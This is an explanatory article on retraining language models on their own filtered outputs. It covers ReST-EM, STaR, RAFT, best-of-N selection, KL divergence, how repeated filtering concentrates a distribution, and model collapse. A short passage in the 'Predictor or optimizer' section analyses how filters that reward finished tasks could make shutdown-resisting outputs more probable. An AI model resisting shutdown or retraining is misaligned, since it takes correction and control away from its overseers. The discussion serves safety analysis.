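# How models drift from their pretrained distribution when retrained on their own filtered outputs

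## The pretrained model, the filter and one round of self-imitation

A language model computes a probability for every token (a word or a piece of one) that might come next in a text. The probability of a whole answer is the product of its tokens' probabilities, each computed given the text before it. In pretraining, developers adjust the model's weights, the numbers that determine these probabilities, until text from an enormous collection of web pages, books and code receives high probability. The result is the pretrained prior, p_0, a distribution over everything that might follow a given prompt. Given a mathematics problem, a pretrained model sometimes writes a correct solution, sometimes a plausible wrong one, and occasionally text that doesn't attempt a solution, such as a forum reply complaining about the problem.

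Correct solutions therefore already have some probability under p_0, and checking a solution is often much easier than writing one. So developers sample many outputs from the model, keep those that pass some filter, train the model on them, and repeat with the improved model. Each repetition also moves the model away from p_0 and toward whatever the filter accepts, which may differ from what the developers wanted.

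### One round, step by step

In *Beyond Human Data*, Singh, Co-Reyes and colleagues (2023) describe a simple version of the procedure, called ReST-EM. They applied it to Google's PaLM 2 models using two training sets, one of 7,500 competition mathematics problems with known answers and one of 2,342 introductory programming problems with unit tests.

1. Draw N outputs from the current model p_k for every prompt. The team drew 32 solutions per mathematics problem and 64 per programming problem, choosing each token among the 40 likeliest and at a temperature of 0.7, a setting that makes likely tokens likelier still.
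2. Score every output 1 or 0. A mathematics solution scores 1 if its final answer matches the known one, and a program scores 1 if it passes the tests. Throw away the zeros.
3. Keep at most ten solutions per problem. Easy problems yield far more correct solutions than hard ones and would otherwise dominate the training data.
4. Fine-tune on the remaining solutions by maximum likelihood: adjust the weights to minimize −Σ ln p(token | everything before it), summed over the tokens of the solutions. ReST-EM starts this step from the original pretrained weights.
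5. Call the result p_{k+1} and go back to step 1.

Step 4 is ordinary supervised learning, as a developer would do with solutions written by people. It is called self-imitation because the model trains on its own solutions. The filter affects the weights only by selecting the training examples.

The filter causes only part of the drift, even in the first round. Sampling at a temperature of 0.7 from the 40 most likely tokens narrows the model's output before filtering, and the cap of ten changes the balance between problems.

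The pass probability s(x) of an output x is 0 or 1 for an answer checker and lies in between for a human rater whose verdicts vary from day to day. Because s(x) measures only passing, a solution with broken reasoning that happens to reach the correct answer has s(x) = 1 under an answer checker.

### The family of methods

Variants of the loop differ mainly in what serves as the filter, which weights each round starts from, and how many samples survive.

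The pattern predates its use on language models. *Thinking Fast and Slow with Deep Learning and Tree Search* (Anthony, Tian and Barber, 2017) introduced expert iteration for the board game Hex. A slow tree search picks moves by running 10,000 simulated games per move, and a fast neural network learns to imitate them. The improved network then guides the next search. Search serves the same purpose as filtering does for text, because it turns the current player into a better one to imitate.

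Zelikman, Wu and colleagues (2022) applied the idea to written reasoning in *STaR*. Their model wrote a rationale and an answer for each question, and they kept the rationales that ended in the right answer. For questions the model missed, they put the correct answer in the prompt as a hint, collected a rationale that led to it, and deleted the hint from the training example. Singh and colleagues tried the hint in preliminary experiments and got many more solutions with right answers but wrong reasoning.

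When there is no answer key, a learned reward model can score the responses. In *RAFT* (2023), Dong, Xiong and colleagues sampled K responses to each prompt and kept the one the reward model ranked highest. With no minimum score, every prompt contributes an example, even when all K responses are poor. In *Reinforced Self-Training (ReST) for Language Modeling*, Gulcehre, Paine and colleagues (2023) used a threshold for machine translation and raised it in stages, fine-tuning several times on one large batch of samples before drawing a new one. ReST-EM simplifies this method. In *Teaching Large Language Models to Reason with Reinforcement Learning*, Havrilla, Du and colleagues (2024) compared a similar loop with PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, on grade-school mathematics, and the simple loop did best in most of their settings.

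Several methods from 2026 change how the outputs are filtered. Zhou, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *The Verifier is the Curriculum*, have a model write complete video game projects and keep those that launch without error in the game engine. In *Self-Verified Distillation* (2026), the model that generates the candidate solutions also checks them. Zhang, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *Embarrassingly Simple Self-Distillation Improves Code Generation*, drop the correctness check. They draw one solution per problem, remove only empty answers and one-line stubs, and train on the rest. The only other selection comes from the sampling settings, which cut off unlikely tokens. With this method, the share of a programming benchmark that one 30-billion-parameter model solved at the first attempt rose from 42.4 to 55.3 percent.

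| Method | Filter | Weights at the start of each round | What enters training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert iteration, Anthony and colleagues | Tree search | Fresh network | The searched move for each sampled position |
| STaR, Zelikman and colleagues | Answer checker | Original | One rationale per question, if correct |
| RAFT, Dong and colleagues | Reward model, ranking | Last model | Best of K |
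| ReST, Gulcehre and colleagues | Reward model, rising threshold | Last model | Everything above the threshold, original data included |
| ReST-EM, Singh and colleagues | Answer checker or unit tests | Original | Up to 10 correct out of 32 or 64 |
| Expert iteration for text, Havrilla and colleagues | Answer checker | Original | All distinct correct solutions out of 96 |
| Launch filter, Zhou and colleagues | Game engine | Original | Working projects out of 8 per brief, plus reference projects |
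| Simple self-distillation, Zhang and colleagues | None for correctness | Original, single round | The one sample drawn |

On-policy self-distillation, a related group of methods, trains on every attempt instead of discarding some. The same model is both teacher and student, but the teacher gets extra information in its prompt. In *Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation*, Hübotter, Lübeck and colleagues (2026) show the teacher an error message or a correct attempt at the same question. They then recompute the probability of each token in the student's attempt given that information, and train the student toward the teacher's probabilities. In *Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning* (2026), the extra information is a demonstration. Here too, methods differ in whether they stay at the original weights. According to *One Symptom, Three Levers* (2026), a critical review, a close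 relative named OPSD freezes the teacher at the starting model, while Hübotter's teacher follows the student with a lag. Nicolicioiu, Pezeshki and Courville (2026) show in *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* that such training can favor attempts that resemble the demonstration over equally correct ones that do not.

Restarting from the original weights prevents one fine-tuning run from building on another, but the new samples still come from p_k, so an output that earlier rounds made rare will be rare in the new training data too. Zelikman and colleagues restarted to avoid overfitting, and Havrilla and colleagues found restarting crucial for the best performance. Teams that continue from the last model use other restraints. Gulcehre and colleagues keep the original human translations in the training mixture so that the model does not diverge,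 and Dong and colleagues offer an optional penalty for distance from the initial model. Each of these methods is an anchor, meaning anything that keeps the trained model close to p_0.

How strongly a round selects depends on how many samples are kept. Keeping only the best of K samples is stricter when K is larger. Keeping every distinct correct solution is less strict, so if a problem has four known solution methods, the next model may learn all four.

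### Measuring distance and success

The usual measure of how far one distribution lies from another is the KL divergence:

KL(p‖q) = Σ p(x) ln( p(x) / q(x) ),

in units that mathematicians call nats. Suppose a problem has two correct methods of solution, p_0 gives each a probability of 0.5, and after some rounds the model gives them 0.9 and 0.1. Then KL(p_k‖p_0) = 0.9 ln 1.8 + 0.1 ln 0.2 ≈ 0.37 nats. In the other direction, KL(p_0‖p_k) = 0.5 ln(0.5/0.9) + 0.5 ln(0.5/0.1) ≈ 0.51. The two differ because each averages over a different distribution.

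If the model abandons the second method completely, KL(p_k‖p_0) rises only to ln 2 ≈ 0.69, while KL(p_0‖p_k) becomes infinite. RAFT uses a penalty of the form KL(p_k‖p_0). Dong and colleagues chose that direction because it discourages outputs that the initial model would almost never produce. However, it penalizes the model only slightly for no longer producing outputs that the initial model did produce.

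Pass@k measures success as the chance that at least one of k sampled answers is correct. To estimate it, evaluators draw n ≥ k answers, count the c correct ones, and compute 1 − C(n−c, k)/C(n, k), where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. With 2 correct answers among 10, the estimates are 0.2 for pass@1 and 1 − 56/252 ≈ 0.78 for pass@5.

Two models can have the same pass@1 and differ widely at larger k. For example, if one model solves each of ten problems half the time, and another always solves five of them and never the other five, both have a pass@1 of 0.5. At k = 10, the first model scores above 0.99 and the second still scores 0.5. A rise in pass@1 can therefore come from new ability or from greater consistency on problems the model could already solve sometimes. Comparing the whole pass@k curve before and after training helps to tell which.

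### Filtered imitation as reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning changes a model to raise its expected reward. Self-imitation is closely related, although reward does not appear in its training step. Singh and colleagues connect the two through expectation-maximization, a statistical method from the 1970s that alternates between solving two simpler problems.

Fix a prompt. The current model's chance of passing is Z_k = Σ p_k(x) s(x). The outputs that survive the filter follow a reweighted distribution,

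q_k(x) = p_k(x) s(x) / Z_k.

If p_k gives probabilities of 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1 to outputs A, B and C, and only B and C pass, then q_k gives 0.8 to B and 0.2 to C. The expectation step is the filtering, which discards the samples that fail and so leaves samples from q_k without calculating its probabilities explicitly. The maximization step is maximum-likelihood training on the remaining samples, which minimizes KL(q_k‖p) over the models p that the network can represent and so moves the model as close to q_k as it can.

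A single inequality ties the steps together. For any distribution q over outputs and any model p with chance of passing Z,

ln Z ≥ E_q[ln s(x)] − KL(q‖p),

where E_q means the average over q. Filtering picks the q that makes the two sides equal for the current model. Fitting then picks the p that makes the right-hand side as large as possible with q fixed. Neither move can lower the bound, so with unlimited samples and a perfect fit, the log of the chance of passing, averaged over the training prompts, never falls from one round to the next. The guarantee is narrow. It covers the training prompts only, and it concerns passing the filter, with all the filter's errors included.

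Zelikman and colleagues reach a similar conclusion by starting from the expected pass rate. Its gradient, the direction in which small changes to the weights raise it fastest, is E[s(x) ∇ ln p(x)]. Failed samples have s(x) = 0, so they contribute nothing to this average, just as they contribute nothing to training once the filter removes them. If training had started from p_k, its first small step would have followed this gradient. After that step the methods differ, because reinforcement learning keeps drawing new samples as the model changes, while self-imitation keeps fitting the same batch.

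Common reinforcement learning algorithms also lower the probability of failed attempts. *Tapered Off-Policy REINFORCE* (2025) points out that leaving failures out gives the training objective an upper limit, which keeps training stable. The two approaches still have similar goals. *Beyond Log Likelihood* (2025) cites a result by Davis and Recht that, for right-or-wrong rewards, several popular reinforcement learning methods optimize an increasing function of the probability of a correct answer. The logarithm in the inequality above is one such function.

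An explicit KL penalty brings them closer still. If training maximizes expected reward R(x) minus β times KL(p‖p_0), the optimal model is proportional to p_0(x) exp(R(x)/β), a standard formula that Nicolicioiu and colleagues restate. If the reward is 0 or 1, then as β approaches zero, the probability of failures goes to zero and the successes keep their relative probabilities under p_0, which is the same distribution that one exact round of filtering produces from p_0.

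### Predictor or optimizer

Without any penalty, the target distribution, as Dong and colleagues define it, puts probability 1 on the highest-reward response to each prompt and 0 on all others. Suppose p_0 gives a standard solution probability 0.9 and an odd one 0.1, and the filter always passes the odd one but passes the standard one only 95 percent of the time, perhaps because a script sometimes misreads the standard solution's format. One exact round of self-imitation changes the probabilities to about 0.895 and 0.105, while maximizing the pass rate alone puts all the probability on the odd solution.

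The model with the 89.5 to 10.5 split behaves like a predictor. It gives outputs the probabilities they would have in the training data, given a condition such as success. The other model optimizes for passing the filter, so its probabilities concentrate on the outputs that pass most often, however rare they were in p_0.

*Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023), an analysis of language models as predictors, treats fine-tuning, like prompting, as a way to condition a predictor. It leaves open how well this description fits models after reinforcement learning from human feedback. The description easily fits a model after one clean round of self-imitation, because the model still predicts what successful text looks like. But developers run several rounds, with finite samples, imperfect fits and filters that make mistakes. At what point do these repeated rounds turn the predictor into something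 else?

A model that optimizes for passing the filter may be more likely than a pure predictor to resist operators who try to shut it down or change its goals. *Conditioning Predictive Models* describes a pure predictor as one that makes the best prediction it can for each output, without trying to make later predictions easier. Shutdown and retraining do not change which continuation is most likely now, so a pure predictor has no evident reason to resist either. But if the filter rewards finished tasks and an interruption would leave a task unfinished, outputs that prevent the interruption pass more often, and each round of retraining makes them more probable. Other filters need not have this effect. One that selects correct sums, for example, does not give the model an interest in its own survival. A pure predictor can still be unsafe, because it will write the lines of an agent that fights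 shutdown whenever such an agent is the most likely author of the text.

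## What repeated exact filtering does to a distribution

Imagine a developer with unlimited samples and a network that can fit any training set perfectly. One round of self-imitation then turns p_k into exactly q_k, which is p_k multiplied by s(x) and rescaled. The next round multiplies by s(x) again, so after k rounds

p_k(x) = p_0(x) · s(x)^k / C_k,

where C_k is the sum of p_0(x) · s(x)^k over all outputs.

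Only p_0 and the filter appear in this formula. It makes no difference whether training restarts from the original weights, as in ReST-EM, or continues from the last model, because a perfect fit reaches the same distribution from either. Restarting can hold a model near p_0 only when the fit is imperfect. Outputs that p_0 never produces stay at zero, however easily they would pass. And if every output has the same pass probability, nothing changes at all. (With finite samples the weights still wander, although *A Distribution-Matching Perspective on LLM Training Algorithms* (2026) proves that their expected change is zero.)

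### Pass-or-fail filters finish in one round

For an answer checker, s(x) is 0 or 1, and raising 0 or 1 to a power leaves it as it was. So p_1 is p_0 conditioned on passing, and p_2, p_3 and all later models are identical to p_1. The first round multiplies the probability of every passing output by the same factor, 1/P_0(pass), where P_0(pass) is the original model's chance of passing. It follows that

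KL(p_1‖p_0) = −ln P_0(pass).

If half of the original outputs pass the filter, the model moves 0.69 nats from its original distribution. It moves 2.3 nats if one in ten passes, and 4.6 if one in a hundred passes. The shift depends on the pass rate for each prompt, so the same round can move a model 4.6 nats on a hard problem but only 0.1 nats on a problem it already solved nine times in ten.

No other way of always passing stays so close to the start. Dymetman (2026), in *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning*, proves this for p_1, which he calls the filtered model. The reason fits on one line. For any distribution q that always passes,

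KL(q‖p_0) = KL(q‖p_1) − ln P_0(pass),

and the first term on the right is zero only when q equals p_1. Maximizing the pass rate does not single out p_1 in this way. A model that gives one correct answer every time also has a pass rate of 1, as does every mixture of correct answers.

*RL's Razor* (2025) contains the same result and a small test of why it matters. On a toy image-classification task, the team calculated the perfectly accurate labeling closest to the original model and trained on it. The resulting model kept more of its earlier skills than one trained by reinforcement learning. The calculation was possible because the task was simple. Nobody can do it for long texts, but filtering gives samples from the corresponding distribution without it.

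In practice, later rounds often still change the distribution, even with a perfect checker. One cause is the sampling temperature T, which raises each token's probability to the power 1/T before rescaling. Suppose a single token decides between two correct methods, and the original model picks them with probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4. At the temperature of 0.7 that Singh and colleagues used, one round makes the split 64 to 36, and five rounds make it 92 to 8, even though the checker passes both methods every time. The effect compounds because each round starts from a distribution that earlier rounds have already sharpened.

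Another cause is that the network may be unable to represent p_1. Dymetman constructed a small example in which each sequence has three tokens from a three-token vocabulary and passes if its first and last tokens match. The base model passes about 35 percent of the time. The model being trained chooses the third token based only on the second, so it cannot reliably copy the first. Self-imitation aims for the maximum-likelihood fit to p_1, which passes only about 39 percent of the time. A second round of filtering would still remove failures, so the one-round result no longer applies.

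Reinforcement learning with a weak KL penalty failed differently in the same toy model, reaching a pass rate near 1 by putting more than 99 percent of the probability on one of the nine valid sequences. This happened because a model that can't coordinate its first and last tokens can still easily repeat a single sequence. Real language models see all the preceding text and are far more flexible. Still, Dymetman points to earlier proofs that for some simple checkers no standard token-by-token model can match p_1 exactly.

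### Noisy filters keep selecting

When pass probabilities lie between 0 and 1, the exponent k matters. Take a model that answers customer complaints in three ways. It apologizes 70 percent of the time, apologizes and explains what went wrong 29 percent of the time, and offers a full refund 1 percent of the time. Human raters pass these replies with probabilities of 0.5, 0.6 and 0.9. The formula gives:

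| Rounds | Apology | Explanation | Refund | Pass rate | KL(p_k‖p_0), nats |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 70% | 29% | 1% | 53% | 0 |
| 1 | 66% | 33% | 1.7% | 54% | 0.006 |
| 5 | 43% | 45% | 12% | 59% | 0.28 |
| 10 | 12% | 30% | 59% | 77% | 2.2 |
| 20 | 0.05% | 0.9% | 99% | 90% | 4.5 |

A developer who stopped after one round would hardly notice a difference. The pass rate rises by six points over the first five rounds and by about three times as much over the next five. The share of explanations first grows as apologies become less common, peaks at about 45 percent in round 6, and then shrinks as refunds become more common. So repeated filtering may nearly eliminate a behavior that it made more common in early rounds.

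The pass rate follows a simple rule. Write Z_k for the pass rate of p_k and Var_k(s) for the variance of the pass probability across that model's outputs. Then

Z_{k+1} = Z_k + Var_k(s) / Z_k.

At the start, nearly all replies have pass probabilities of 0.5 or 0.6, so the variance is small and the pass rate rises slowly. Once refunds make up a sizable share of replies, the variance is large and the pass rate climbs quickly. Near the end, almost every reply is a refund, so further filtering changes little.

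How long can rarity protect the original mix? The odds between two outputs change by the same factor in every round, the ratio of their pass probabilities. Refunds start 29 times rarer than explanations and gain on them by a factor of 0.9/0.6 = 1.5 per round, so they overtake them in round 9, since ln 29 / ln 1.5 ≈ 8.3. If refunds had started at one in a million, they would have overtaken explanations in round 32. Making the behavior 10,000 times rarer delays it by only 23 rounds. (This relies on unlimited samples, since a model that draws a few thousand replies may never produce a one-in-a-million reply for the filter to pass.)

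With enough rounds, p_k approaches p_0 restricted to the outputs with the highest pass probability. In this example, that limit contains only refunds and is ln 100 ≈ 4.6 nats from p_0. If several outputs tie for the highest pass probability, they keep their relative probabilities from p_0, which is the original model's only remaining influence. Enough rounds of filtering therefore produce a model that maximizes its chance of passing the filter, even if the filter is noisy and each round only trains the model to imitate outputs that passed.

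### Keeping the best of N

Some methods, such as RAFT, keep the highest-scoring output of each batch instead of passing or failing each output separately. Whether an output is kept then depends on the other outputs in its batch, so it has no fixed pass probability, but the effect of repeated rounds is still easy to calculate.

Let F(x) be the chance that a fresh sample from p_0 scores no higher than x. The best of N samples scores no higher than x only if all N of them do, which has probability F(x)^N. If scores are continuous, selection multiplies the probability density at x by N · F(x)^(N−1), an expression that *The Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment with Memory* (2026) derives formally. If we then draw N samples from the new model and keep the best, the chance that it scores no higher than x is (F(x)^N)^N = F(x)^(N²). As Sessa, Dadashi and colleagues (2024) note in *BOND*, repeating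 best-of-N selection k times is equivalent to taking the best of N^k samples from the starting model.

Ten rounds of best-of-4 use only 40 samples per prompt, but they select as strictly as choosing the best of about a million samples from the original model.

To get the KL divergence, set n = N^k and average the logarithm of the factor n · F^(n−1) over the selected outputs. Among those outputs the average of ln F is −1/n, so the divergence is ln n − (n−1)/n. In terms of rounds,

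KL(p_k‖p_0) = k · ln N − 1 + N^(−k).

Each round after the first few adds about ln N. For N = 4 the figures are:

| Rounds | Equivalent single selection | Chance of outscoring a sample from p_0 | KL(p_k‖p_0) | KL(p_0‖p_k) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Best of 4 | 80% | 0.64 | 1.6 |
| 2 | Best of 16 | 94% | 1.84 | 12.2 |
| 3 | Best of 64 | 98.5% | 3.17 | 58.8 |

The third column is n/(n+1), so it can rise by only another 1.5 percentage points after round 3. A developer who compares each new model with the original will therefore see almost no further gain, even though the KL divergence keeps growing by about 1.39 nats a round.

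The last column uses the formula n − 1 − ln n from *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models* (2024). It grows much faster because it averages over the original model's outputs, most of which the selected model almost never produces. After three rounds, an output with the median original score is more than 10^17 times less likely than it was originally.

These figures hold only if there are no ties. *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) shows that ln n − (n−1)/n, which many earlier papers treated as the exact divergence, is in general only an upper bound. Its counterexample is a model with two equally likely outputs, one better than the other. Selection can at most make the better output certain, so the divergence never exceeds ln 2 ≈ 0.69, while the formula grows without limit as n increases.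 The formula can be badly wrong for yes-or-no questions, but it is usually accurate for long texts. By the paper's bound, if no output has a probability above one in a million, the formula's error at n = 64 is below 0.01 nats.

Ties are most common in best-of-N when the score is pass-or-fail, since outputs can receive only two scores. If 10 percent of the original outputs are correct, best-of-4 selects a wrong output only when all four samples are wrong, so the pass rate rises from 10 percent to 34, 81, and then 99.9 percent over three rounds. Because ties are broken at random, correct outputs keep their relative probabilities, and the model approaches the same p_1 that discarding all failures would have given in one round.

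Ranking outputs also discards the size of the differences between their scores. If two equally common outputs pass a noisy pass-or-fail filter with probabilities 0.900 and 0.901, it takes more than 600 rounds for one to become twice as common as the other. But if a reward model always scores them 0.900 and 0.901, the second wins every comparison between them, just as it would if the gap were 0.5. Best-of-N therefore turns small but consistent score differences into strong selection within a few rounds.

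Sessa and colleagues tested repetition in real training, using a loss that combines imitation of the best sample with a reinforcement learning term. On a summarization task, models trained toward a single best-of-4, best-of-8 or best-of-16 selection stopped gaining reward early. Models that repeatedly learned a best-of-2 or best-of-4 selection from their own latest version kept gaining reward and moving away from the starting model. In a related experiment on Gemma 7B, an open Google model, the KL divergence grew roughly linearly during training. This is what we would expect if each round adds about ln N, although the team gradually updated the model that supplied the samples instead of training in separate rounds.

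### When people pick their favorites

Users of the image generator Midjourney receive four pictures for a prompt and choose which one to enlarge. The public dataset JourneyDB contains such enlarged pictures, so a model trained on it learns from images people have already selected. In *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Curated Data Provably Optimize Human Preferences*, Ferbach, Bertrand and colleagues (2024) studied mathematically what happens when a model is repeatedly retrained only on its own selected outputs.

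In their K-choice model, the current model draws K candidates and a person picks one of them. The chance of picking candidate x_i is

e^{r(x_i)} / (e^{r(x_1)} + … + e^{r(x_K)}),

where r is the reward, a number for how much people like the output. Better candidates usually win, but not always. The next model then learns the distribution of the winners exactly.

One round multiplies the probability of x by the average of K · e^{r(x)} / (e^{r(x)} + the sum of e^r over the K − 1 other samples). This factor is always below K, so when K is four, no picture can become more than four times as likely in one round. As K grows, the average of e^r over the other samples converges to the current model's average, and the factor approaches e^{r(x)} divided by that average. *Q-Probe* (2024) proves a matching limit for choosing among samples when a model answers, without retraining.

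In this large-K limit, e^{r(x)} plays the role of the pass probability, and after t rounds

p_t(x) ∝ p_0(x) · e^{t·r(x)}.

This distribution is also the optimum of reinforcement learning with a KL penalty of strength β = 1/t, where t is the number of filtering rounds. Ten rounds of filtering lead to the same model as reinforcement learning with a penalty of strength 0.1, although no step computes a reward or imposes a penalty. After twenty rounds, the equivalent penalty strength is 0.05.

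For finite K, Ferbach and colleagues prove that the average of e^r rises each round by at least (K−1)/K times the variance of e^r divided by its maximum. The variance shrinks toward zero as lower-reward outputs disappear. If p_0 gives the highest reward level positive probability, the model converges to p_0 restricted to outputs at that level. If that level has zero probability under p_0, as a single best point would in a continuous space, the model keeps contracting toward it without reaching a final distribution.

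One experiment illustrates this with a model of points in eight clusters. The reward was constant and at its highest within a fixed distance of one cluster's center, and decreased beyond that distance. The model stopped generating points in the other seven clusters. The theory predicts that points within that distance keep their original spread, because they all receive the same reward.

The team also ran the loop on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes such as airplanes and cats. In each of ten rounds, their image generator produced 50,000 pictures, simulated choices selected 2,500 of them, and the generator trained on that selection. A separate classifier, about 92 percent accurate, supplied the reward. When the reward was the classifier's probability that a picture showed an airplane, airplanes came to dominate the generator's output.

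A second reward was the classifier's confidence in whichever class it considered most likely. This reward did not specify a class, but the class proportions still grew more unequal each round because the classifier is more confident about some classes than others. Mixing in real photographs kept the proportions roughly even. The experiment used small pictures and a simulated chooser, but the mechanism does not depend on images. Any trait that correlates with the score will spread, even if nobody meant to select for it.

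People also differ in taste, and *Convergence and Stability Analysis of Self-Consuming Generative Models with Heterogeneous Human Curation* (Zhao, Fu and Pham, 2025) adds these differences to the model as random variation. If the disagreement is equally large for all outputs, the limit is the same as before. If it varies between outputs, selection in the large-K limit depends on the average of e^{reward} over people, which favors outputs that divide opinion. When tastes are normally distributed with variance σ², this is equivalent to adding σ²/2 to an output's mean reward. A picture that some people love and others hate can therefore beat one that everyone mildly likes, because a picture needs some people to like it strongly to win against many candidates.

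Zhao and colleagues also show that a tiny change in the rewards can completely change the limit of pure retraining. If two outputs tie for the highest reward, both remain indefinitely, but if the reward of one increases by any amount, only that one remains after enough rounds. Real projects run a limited number of rounds, so a small enough difference may not have a noticeable effect.

### Counting the same evidence again

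*RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (Korbak, Perez and Buckley, 2022) gives a way to tell when such a model is still making a sensible prediction. They point out that without a KL penalty, reinforcement learning would concentrate on the highest-reward text even with better exploration or a reward that captured human preferences perfectly.

With the penalty, the optimum is

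p*(x) ∝ p_0(x) · exp(r(x)/β).

If C is the sum of the right-hand side over all texts, the penalized objective for a model p equals β · (ln C − KL(p‖p*)), so it is largest when p = p*. Korbak and colleagues read this formula as Bayes's rule, the standard method for revising probabilities given evidence. The pretrained model is the prior, exp(r(x)/β) is the strength of the evidence in favor of x, and p* is the posterior, the revised distribution. One of their examples is a chatbot that must never curse. The evidence term is 0 for texts with a curse and 1 for all others, so the clean texts keep their relative probabilities, just as they do after one round with a deterministic filter.

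A single round with a noisy filter also applies Bayes's rule correctly. The evidence is that a reply passed, and s(x) is the chance that reply x would pass. Someone who knows how often the complaint-answering model gave each reply before the round, and learns only that a certain reply passed, should conclude that it was a refund with probability 1.7 percent. After one round, the model offers a refund exactly 1.7 percent of the time.

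After ten rounds, the model offers a refund 59 percent of the time. Each reply passed only one check, but 59 percent would be the right probability for a reply that had passed ten independent checks. After the first round, the replies being checked came from a model that already reflected the raters' preferences.

The error is like a doctor counting one test result ten times. Suppose a disease affects one person in a hundred, and the test is positive for 90 percent of the sick and 50 percent of the healthy. One positive result raises the probability of disease from 1 percent to 1.8 percent. Counting it ten times raises the probability to 78 percent, even though the doctor has learned nothing more about the patient.

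*Conditioning Predictive Models* explains that a strong KL penalty corresponds to a modest update on the reward, while a weak one treats the reward as close to certain truth. Since t rounds of filtering correspond to a penalty strength of β = 1/t, each extra round increases the certainty given to the reward without adding evidence for it. Deterministic filters avoid this problem because conditioning on a certain fact a second time has no effect.

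Repetition can still be useful. Suppose half of a model's answers are correct, and a noisy checker passes correct answers 95 percent of the time and wrong ones 20 percent of the time. One round raises the share of correct answers to 83 percent, and three rounds raise it to 99 percent. A developer who cares about correctness will prefer the three-round model, even though it no longer matches the distribution of answers that passed one check. But extra rounds magnify every difference in pass probability, including when the checker passes one layout slightly more often than another for no good reason.

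How much this matters depends on what the developer wants from the model. For a translation or a summary, a developer might want only the single best output, so a model that concentrates on it has not failed. A developer who wants variety could reward it directly. Korbak and colleagues grant part of this, but they answer that a full distribution also shows how uncertain the model is, and that the single most probable output is often poor. Their argument concerns individual texts, and models that act over many steps raise further questions. Even for individual texts, the case for concentrating on the top-scoring output depends on how reliable the score is, so a developer who doubts the filter has a reason to stop retraining while p_0 still has some influence.

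Rounds that use different filters can avoid counting the same evidence twice. If the first round checks whether a program passes its tests and a person judges its readability in the second, the resulting distribution is proportional to p_0(x) · s_1(x) · s_2(x). This is the correct posterior for programs that pass both checks if the two verdicts on a given program are independent.

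## Model collapse: what is lost when each round sees a finite sample

In practice, each round draws a limited number of samples, so a model trained on them can lose parts of the distribution that exact filtering would keep. These losses add up over rounds. Researchers call this model collapse. As models train on earlier models' outputs, the distribution first loses its rare parts and later most of its variance. Collapse doesn't require a filter, so the simplest case is a developer who keeps every sample.

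### How rare outputs disappear

Suppose a model solves a geometry problem by an unusual method 1 percent of the time. The developer draws 32 solutions, as many as Singh and colleagues drew per mathematics problem, and trains the next model on all of them. The chance that none of the 32 uses the unusual method is 0.99^32, or about 72 percent. When that happens, a next model that exactly reproduces the frequencies in its training set gives the method probability zero. Later rounds can't bring it back, because each model trains only on what the previous one generated.

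In the other 28 percent of cases, the method appears at least once, and its share rises to 1/32 or more. Averaged over many such problems, the share stays at 1 percent. A developer who tracks only the average share of unusual methods across a benchmark would see no change, even though most of the problems no longer have their unusual method.

After enough rounds, only one method remains for each problem, because random sampling can change any share except 0 or 100 percent. *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues, 2024) shows that each method's chance of being the one that remains equals its original probability. So the 1 percent method takes over about one problem in a hundred and disappears from the rest.

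Variety, measured as the chance that two random solutions use different methods, falls on average by a fraction 1/n each round, where n is the number of training samples per problem. It halves in about 22 rounds for n = 32 and in fewer than seven for n = 10.

How long an output survives depends mostly on how many copies of it the first training set contains. By a formula that Suresh, Thangaraj and Khandavally (2024) derive in *Rate of Model Collapse in Recursive Training*, an output with one copy in a large training set has roughly a 16 percent chance of surviving ten rounds, while one with 20 copies has a 97 percent chance. Common words in a web-sized corpus are therefore safe for a very long time, but a rare solution to a problem with only a few dozen samples per round can be lost much sooner.

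### How variance shrinks

The factor 1 − 1/n also applies to numerical outputs. If a model generates numbers from a Gaussian distribution (a bell curve), each round of retraining can fit a new Gaussian by maximum likelihood to n numbers drawn from the previous one. The fitted variance is the average squared distance of the numbers from their own mean. This is never larger than their average squared distance from the true mean, so the fitted variance is too small, on average by a factor of 1 − 1/n. With n = 100, the expected variance halves in about 69 rounds, because 0.99^69 ≈ 0.5.

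Each round also makes the mean drift at random, and in expectation the squared error of the mean grows by exactly as much as the variance shrinks. If many developers ran this loop separately, their models would together still cover the original range, but each would cover only a different, narrow part of it.

Correcting the bias in the variance estimate doesn't prevent collapse. Suresh and colleagues study the corrected estimate, which divides by n − 1 instead of n and keeps the expected variance constant. They prove that the variance still goes to zero with probability 1. Each round multiplies the variance by a random factor that averages 1, but the product of many such factors is usually less than 1. For example, raising the variance by 50 percent in one round and cutting it by 50 percent in another leaves 75 percent of it. The average across runs stays constant because a few runs have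 very large variance. Without the correction, the variance of a typical run also falls faster than the average, halving in about 34 rounds rather than the 69 given above.

### What neural networks change

A language model gives every token some probability above zero, so a method that is missing from the samples becomes rarer but not impossible. The model also applies what it learns from one prompt to others. If thousands of problems each contribute up to ten solutions, a general technique can survive even when it is missing from the samples for most of the problems it would solve. A trick that works on only one problem can't be reinforced by samples from the others.

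Besides finite sampling, Shumailov and colleagues list two sources of error. A network may be unable to represent the distribution, and the training procedure may miss the best fit even with unlimited data. These errors can create new outputs as well as remove old ones. If a network gives a little probability to nonsense, some nonsense enters the next training set, and the next network learns it as if it were real. *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (2026) notes that the loop also includes repeatedly fine-tuning a pretrained model on generated data, as self-imitation does.

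### Replacing old data or keeping it

Shumailov and colleagues tested the effect on OPT-125M, a small language model from Meta. They fine-tuned it on Wikipedia text, had it write a continuation of every 64-token passage, trained the next generation on the continuations, and repeated this for nine generations. They measured perplexity on real text, which rises as a model's predictions get worse. *Position* (Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues, 2025) reports that perplexity rose at first and then settled 12.5 to 50 percent above the first model's level. When Shumailov's team mixed a random 10 percent of the original data into every generation, the damage was minor.

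Later generations produced more and more text to which the first model assigned very high probability, along with some that it would never have generated. Finite sampling probably explains only part of the narrowing, because the team generated text with beam search, a decoding method that itself favors high-probability continuations.

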